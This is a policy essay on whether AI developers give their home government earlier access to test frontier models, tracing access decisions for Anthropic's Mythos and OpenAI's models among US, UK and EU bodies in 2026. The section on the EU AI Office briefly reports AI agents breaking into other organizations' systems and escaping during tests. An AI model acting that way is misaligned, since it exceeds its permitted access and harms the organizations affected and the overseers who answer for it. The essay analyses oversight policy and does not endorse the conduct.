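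A permanent legal role would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, but would not by itself guarantee public reports. Congress could require CAISI to publish a report on each model within a fixed time after release, leaving out details that would help attackers. It could also require officials who want to withhold a whole report to explain why to a congressional committee.

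## Do developers favor their home government?

An independent tester still can't warn its own country in time if developers show their models to other governments first. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers in September 2026, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

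A developer shows home-state favoritism when it gives its own country's government better access than other governments, and no difference in testing skill, security or exposure to risk justifies it. Labor economists looking for wage discrimination face a similar problem, so they compare workers with the same jobs and qualifications and treat only the remaining pay gap as a sign of discrimination. An ideal test of favoritism would compare two governments that differ only in whether the developer comes from their country. No such pair exists, so it makes more sense to work out what each explanation predicts and see which predictions fail.

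The preference must also be the developer's own. A company that keeps a model from Britain because the White House asked it to may not care which government sees the model first. British testers lose access whether the company or the White House made the decision, but in the second case they would have to complain to the US government.

### Other reasons to treat governments differently

| Explanation | Who should see a model first | What would count against it |
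|---|---|---|
| Home-state favoritism | The developer's own government, even if a foreign one tests better and faces the same risk | A foreign government sees models before the developer's own |
| Testing skill | The best testers, wherever they are | A developer drops a strong tester and keeps a weaker one |
| Security of the model | Governments that are least likely to leak it | A developer drops a trusted ally whose testers never hold the weights |
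| Where harm would fall | Countries whose people will use the model or suffer attacks with it | A model goes on sale in a country whose testers haven't seen it |
| Commercial ties | Governments that buy from the developer or welcome its investments | Access begins before the deals, or stops in spite of them |
| Instructions from the home state | Whoever the home state allows | Access changes although the instructions don't |
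| Avoidance of penalties | Bodies that can't fine the developer or ban its products | A developer volunteers a model to a body that can |

Differences in governments' skill, security and exposure to harm can justify unequal access, but commercial ties and fear of penalties can't. Those last two reasons don't depend on nationality, so a developer acting on them could treat foreign governments unfairly without favoring its home government.

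For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is also the most powerful one, so their behavior alone can't show whether they act from loyalty or respect for power. Developers elsewhere provide little additional evidence. Chinese law requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, so officials in Beijing don't depend on what developers volunteer. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London. Google let the British test Gemini Ultra more than two years before it signed an agreement with CAISI. The American institute barely existed when Google launched the model, however, so the earlier British test may not reflect loyalty to Britain.

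### Mythos in London and Brussels

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to selected partners. The core group was 12 American technology companies, and 40 other organizations got access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. UK AISI also tested Mythos, which was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

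Officials in the European Union knew much less. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not been able to test the model. In May the director of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that the Office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access either.

Britain and Germany are both foreign to Anthropic, so a preference for the home government can't explain this difference. Testing skill is a better explanation. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay more than the usual government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them evaluated models, and by the previous fall it was struggling to fill senior posts because of rigid pay scales and slow hiring. The Decoder concluded that Europe lacked a body that could work with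 developers at the same technical level. It thought Anthropic was willing to cooperate, since the company had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

The law also treated keeping Mythos private differently from selling it. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said Brussels had no say because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. CMS thought the company could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before that point. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August anyway. Anthropic could therefore refuse access in April without legal penalty, and it may have seen little advantage in helping a future regulator study its most alarming model.

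### Two offers to the European Union

On May 11, Politico reported that OpenAI was offering the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, led the talks for OpenAI. He wrote to the Commission that the company had also started contacting member states, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

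A company determined to avoid regulators would not have done this. The Commission would be able to fine OpenAI in less than three months. But Osborne presented the model as a way to defend Europe's institutions and utilities, and did not invite the AI Office to inspect it. Officials who use a model to find security flaws in their own networks learn some of what it can do, but they have no reason to ask whether its developer is complying with the AI Act.

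OpenAI could also win goodwill at Anthropic's expense. The week before, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

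Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access within days, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. The offer is hard to reconcile with favoritism toward a home government. It also suggests that the prospect of penalties can encourage a developer to give access, although Anthropic may have needed those weeks to work out the terms.

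Two weeks after the ban, the administration let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All the recipients were American. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models. To get them lifted, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The ban therefore gave American officials earlier access to Anthropic's models, while foreign governments got nothing in return for the weeks they lost.

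UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July 25. ENISA began testing it on September 10, ten weeks after the restrictions ended. Euronews' headline, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), was slightly out of date, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier and ENISA did not have it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA was by then also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for a week.

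The June ban covered both Britain and the EU, so it can't explain why the EU waited so much longer. UK AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model and already had a working relationship with Anthropic, which probably saved time. ENISA is a sensible place to send a hacking model because it is a cybersecurity agency, but it also has no power to fine an AI developer. The European Commission does have that power, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Commission's AI Office.

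### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on September 1. In the announcement, which Jones quotes, the company said it was coordinating with the American government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left out UK AISI, but its statement implies that American officials had a say in when foreigners could use the model.

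Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before release. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical". Both developers were American, both models were very good at hacking, and the British testers were the same people, so neither nationality nor skill can explain why the institute got early access to one model and not the other.

Exposure to harm might explain why the two companies treated British testers differently. OpenAI was about to sell Astra widely, so British companies and criminals would soon be using it, whereas Anthropic was giving Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organizations. British testers therefore had a more urgent need to see Astra. Anthropic also had more reason to be careful, because it had lost its newest models to a government ban three months earlier and OpenAI had not.

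On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", Stan reports.

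If that was already the policy at the start of September, the British test of Astra shows that UK AISI could still examine a model before release, as long as the Americans had finished in time. If they hadn't, either OpenAI ignored the policy or the official exaggerated how long it had existed. The companies launched more models on September 22, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the American request with these launches, but neither company confirmed that it had kept the models from UK AISI. If they did, exposure to harm can't have been the reason, since British customers could presumably use the models before British testers had seen them.

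Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't obviously require Britain to wait. British tests don't slow American repairs, and a flaw that UK AISI finds in widely used software can be fixed in both countries. American officials might worry about leaks, or about what UK AISI passes on to British intelligence. But the institute has never needed a model's weights for its tests, and models may be easier to steal from the companies themselves. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, letting British testers query a model adds little to the existing risk.

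The remark about American companies, which has nothing to do with risk or skill, is the clearest statement of home-state favoritism in any of these cases, but it came from the home government, not a developer.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had withdrawn its request after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said American developers could now share models with Britain without angering the administration. The next day Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

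The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. The reports of the reversal don't mention whether UK AISI has tested Mythos 5.1 since. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggested it put more effort into work that doesn't depend on unreleased models, such as helping British testing firms grow.

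### Which explanations fit

American developers have not consistently favored their own government. UK AISI got some of their models before its American counterpart had signed an agreement with any company. In early 2024, when most of these developers had failed to give Britain the access they had promised, they are not known to have given it to the United States instead. As late as June 2026, Anthropic was offering a hacking model to the EU.

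Testing skill helps to explain why Britain did better than the EU, but not why Britain had to wait for the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. A developer that cared only about skill would have dropped CAISI first. This comparison leaves out the NSA, which also examines models for the American government and may be better at hacking than either institute. But the NSA's skill doesn't explain excluding UK AISI, because a developer can use both.

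Fear of penalties doesn't simply lead developers to withhold models from a government either. American officials now see the models first, even though their government took Anthropic's models off the market within a day. The EU can impose large fines but has not yet fined a frontier developer under the AI Act, and no developer has confirmed giving the AI Office an unreleased model. Developers seem to respond more to powers that a government has used than to unused ones.

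Instructions from Washington are the best explanation for the changes in access in 2026. Before the June ban, Anthropic had let Britain test Mythos and offered it to the EU. After the ban, it gave access only to Americans until officials allowed wider access, and by October British access depended on whether the White House objected. American control may extend beyond government testers. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval of their partner lists for restricted cyber models. The White House calls this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

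Instructions from the American government can't explain every difference in access. The White House is not known to have told Anthropic to withhold Mythos from the EU in April while letting Britain have it. OpenAI and Anthropic also treated UK AISI differently from each other in the same week of September, when both presumably knew what American officials wanted. Britain's advantage over the EU seems to come from its skilled testers and established relationship with developers, while the American government's advantage over Britain seems to come mostly from its own demands.

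Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy group founded by the former British prime minister, expects those demands to continue. McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against this, since a government determined to keep its models to itself would probably not have given in so quickly. But it also shows that Washington could easily change its mind again.

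### How the EU AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has so far used its new powers mainly to ask questions. Its first formal requests, in August, went to more than 30 companies. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited by Cornelißen. Regnier said some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler notes that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about how they manage serious risks. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test and evaluate models, so it seems to be preparing to do more than ask questions.

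On September 11, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to fix their own problems. He warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Before ordering such a step, the Commission would normally hold talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

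OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about two of the incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

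A developer can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers to such a request, or for refusing the Commission access to a model. But there is no public sign that the Office has formally demanded access to a model, ordered a developer to change one, or fined anyone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in Europe complain that enforcement is slow and under-resourced.

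The Office may also have less power over unreleased models than it appears to. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers a developer's internal testing, so the Office might have no authority over agents that escaped during tests. A developer could use the same argument to refuse early access. The Commission would have a stronger case once the developer had prepared the model for sale in Europe, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must finish assessing a model's risks two weeks before it goes on sale. The Office could then hope for about two weeks with the model at most.

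No one knows how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to a formal demand for an unreleased model. The AI Office hasn't asked them for one, so they can't be accused of refusing. The Office may have had access and kept it secret, but the Commission has been willing to discuss its requests for documents, and ENISA's access became public the day it started.

A British law requiring tests would have a similar limit. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the release of Mythos 5.1 that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling there.

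### British agreements and American investment

Britain has offered developers partnerships with its government as well as good testers. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and in July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI. OpenAI said it would expand its London office, explore investing in British data centers and share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it says deepens their partnership.

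These agreements could be part of an exchange in which developers give Britain early access in return for customers and political support. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before it signed its memorandum with the British government, so the memorandum can't have caused that access, though it may have given Anthropic a further reason to continue. It did not guarantee access, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain in September 2026 while the memorandum was still in place.

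Investment doesn't match access very well either. When President Trump visited Britain in September 2025, Microsoft promised to invest about $30 billion there over four years, Google promised £5 billion over two, and OpenAI announced a data center project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale. Microsoft promised by far the most but didn't announce a testing agreement with UK AISI until May 2026. Anthropic was not one of the big investors that week, but it had been sharing models for over a year.

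Investment also can't be a developer's reward for giving Britain access, because the developer is the one investing. A company might offer both investment and early access in the hope of cheap electricity, quick planning decisions and light regulation. Labour's promised law on the most powerful models has still not appeared, which suits the developers. But the government had other reasons to delay it, including its wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and the delay also benefits developers that gave Britain no early access.

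The lawyer Preston Byrne wrote that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. No developer or official has given this regulation as a reason for withholding a model. If it did matter, the White House would probably have asked for some concession on speech before it restored access in October, and nobody has reported one.

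### What a company owes its own government

Suppose Anthropic had been free to choose who saw Mythos 5.1 first, and had chosen American officials. Whether that would have been wrong depends on whether a company owes more to its own government than to other governments whose people face the same danger.

The case for putting the home government first is that it carries most of the responsibility, so it seems fair for it to get the earliest information. American courts enforce Anthropic's contracts, and American agencies help protect it from foreign spies. American voters can also punish officials who handle a dangerous model badly, while Anthropic's customers in Britain can't vote in the United States and British ministers have little control over the company.

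A model like Mythos is also a potential weapon. A foreign government that tests it learns how to defend itself, but also learns what American cyber forces may soon be able to do. It might also use the model for its own attacks. Nobody expects an arms manufacturer to show foreign officials a new missile without its own government's permission, even if the missile could one day be used against their country.

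One argument against favoring the home government is that a company that creates a risk owes a warning to the people who may suffer from it, wherever they live. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible and ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another. The British Cabinet Office similarly told ITPro that the risks of AI "do not stop at national borders".

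The philosopher Robert Goodin's 1988 article *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* offers a way to combine the two views. Goodin argued that people have general duties to everyone, and that making each state responsible for its own citizens is a way of dividing up the work. On this view, the American government should look after Americans first. But the British government has the same responsibility to people in Britain, and it can't meet it if nobody tells it about upcoming models. A company that helps its own government because of this division of labor has the same reason to help other governments.

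Chatham House also argues on practical grounds that an AI-enabled attack that set off a global financial crash would hurt the United States along with everyone else, and that U.S. officials would have less evidence to work with if they had shut out allied testers. This argument is strongest for allies with skilled testers, such as Britain. It gives an American company little reason to share a hacking model with a hostile government, even though people in that country may be just as exposed to an attack.

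A company can reasonably let its own government go first if the delay for others is short, but it is harder to justify making them wait until attackers have something similar. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that measure, a model as capable as the first Mythos might have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. Britain had tested Mythos by mid-April, but ENISA first got to test a Mythos model in September, after that period had begun.

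A developer could reduce the harm without giving every government a powerful hacking tool. It could tell foreign security agencies which widely used programs its model had broken into, so that they could protect their hospitals and power stations. They would have to rely on the company's account of what else the model could do, which is a poor substitute for testing it. But such a warning would pose much less risk to the United States than sharing the model, so American officials would have a much weaker reason to ask the company to withhold the warning.
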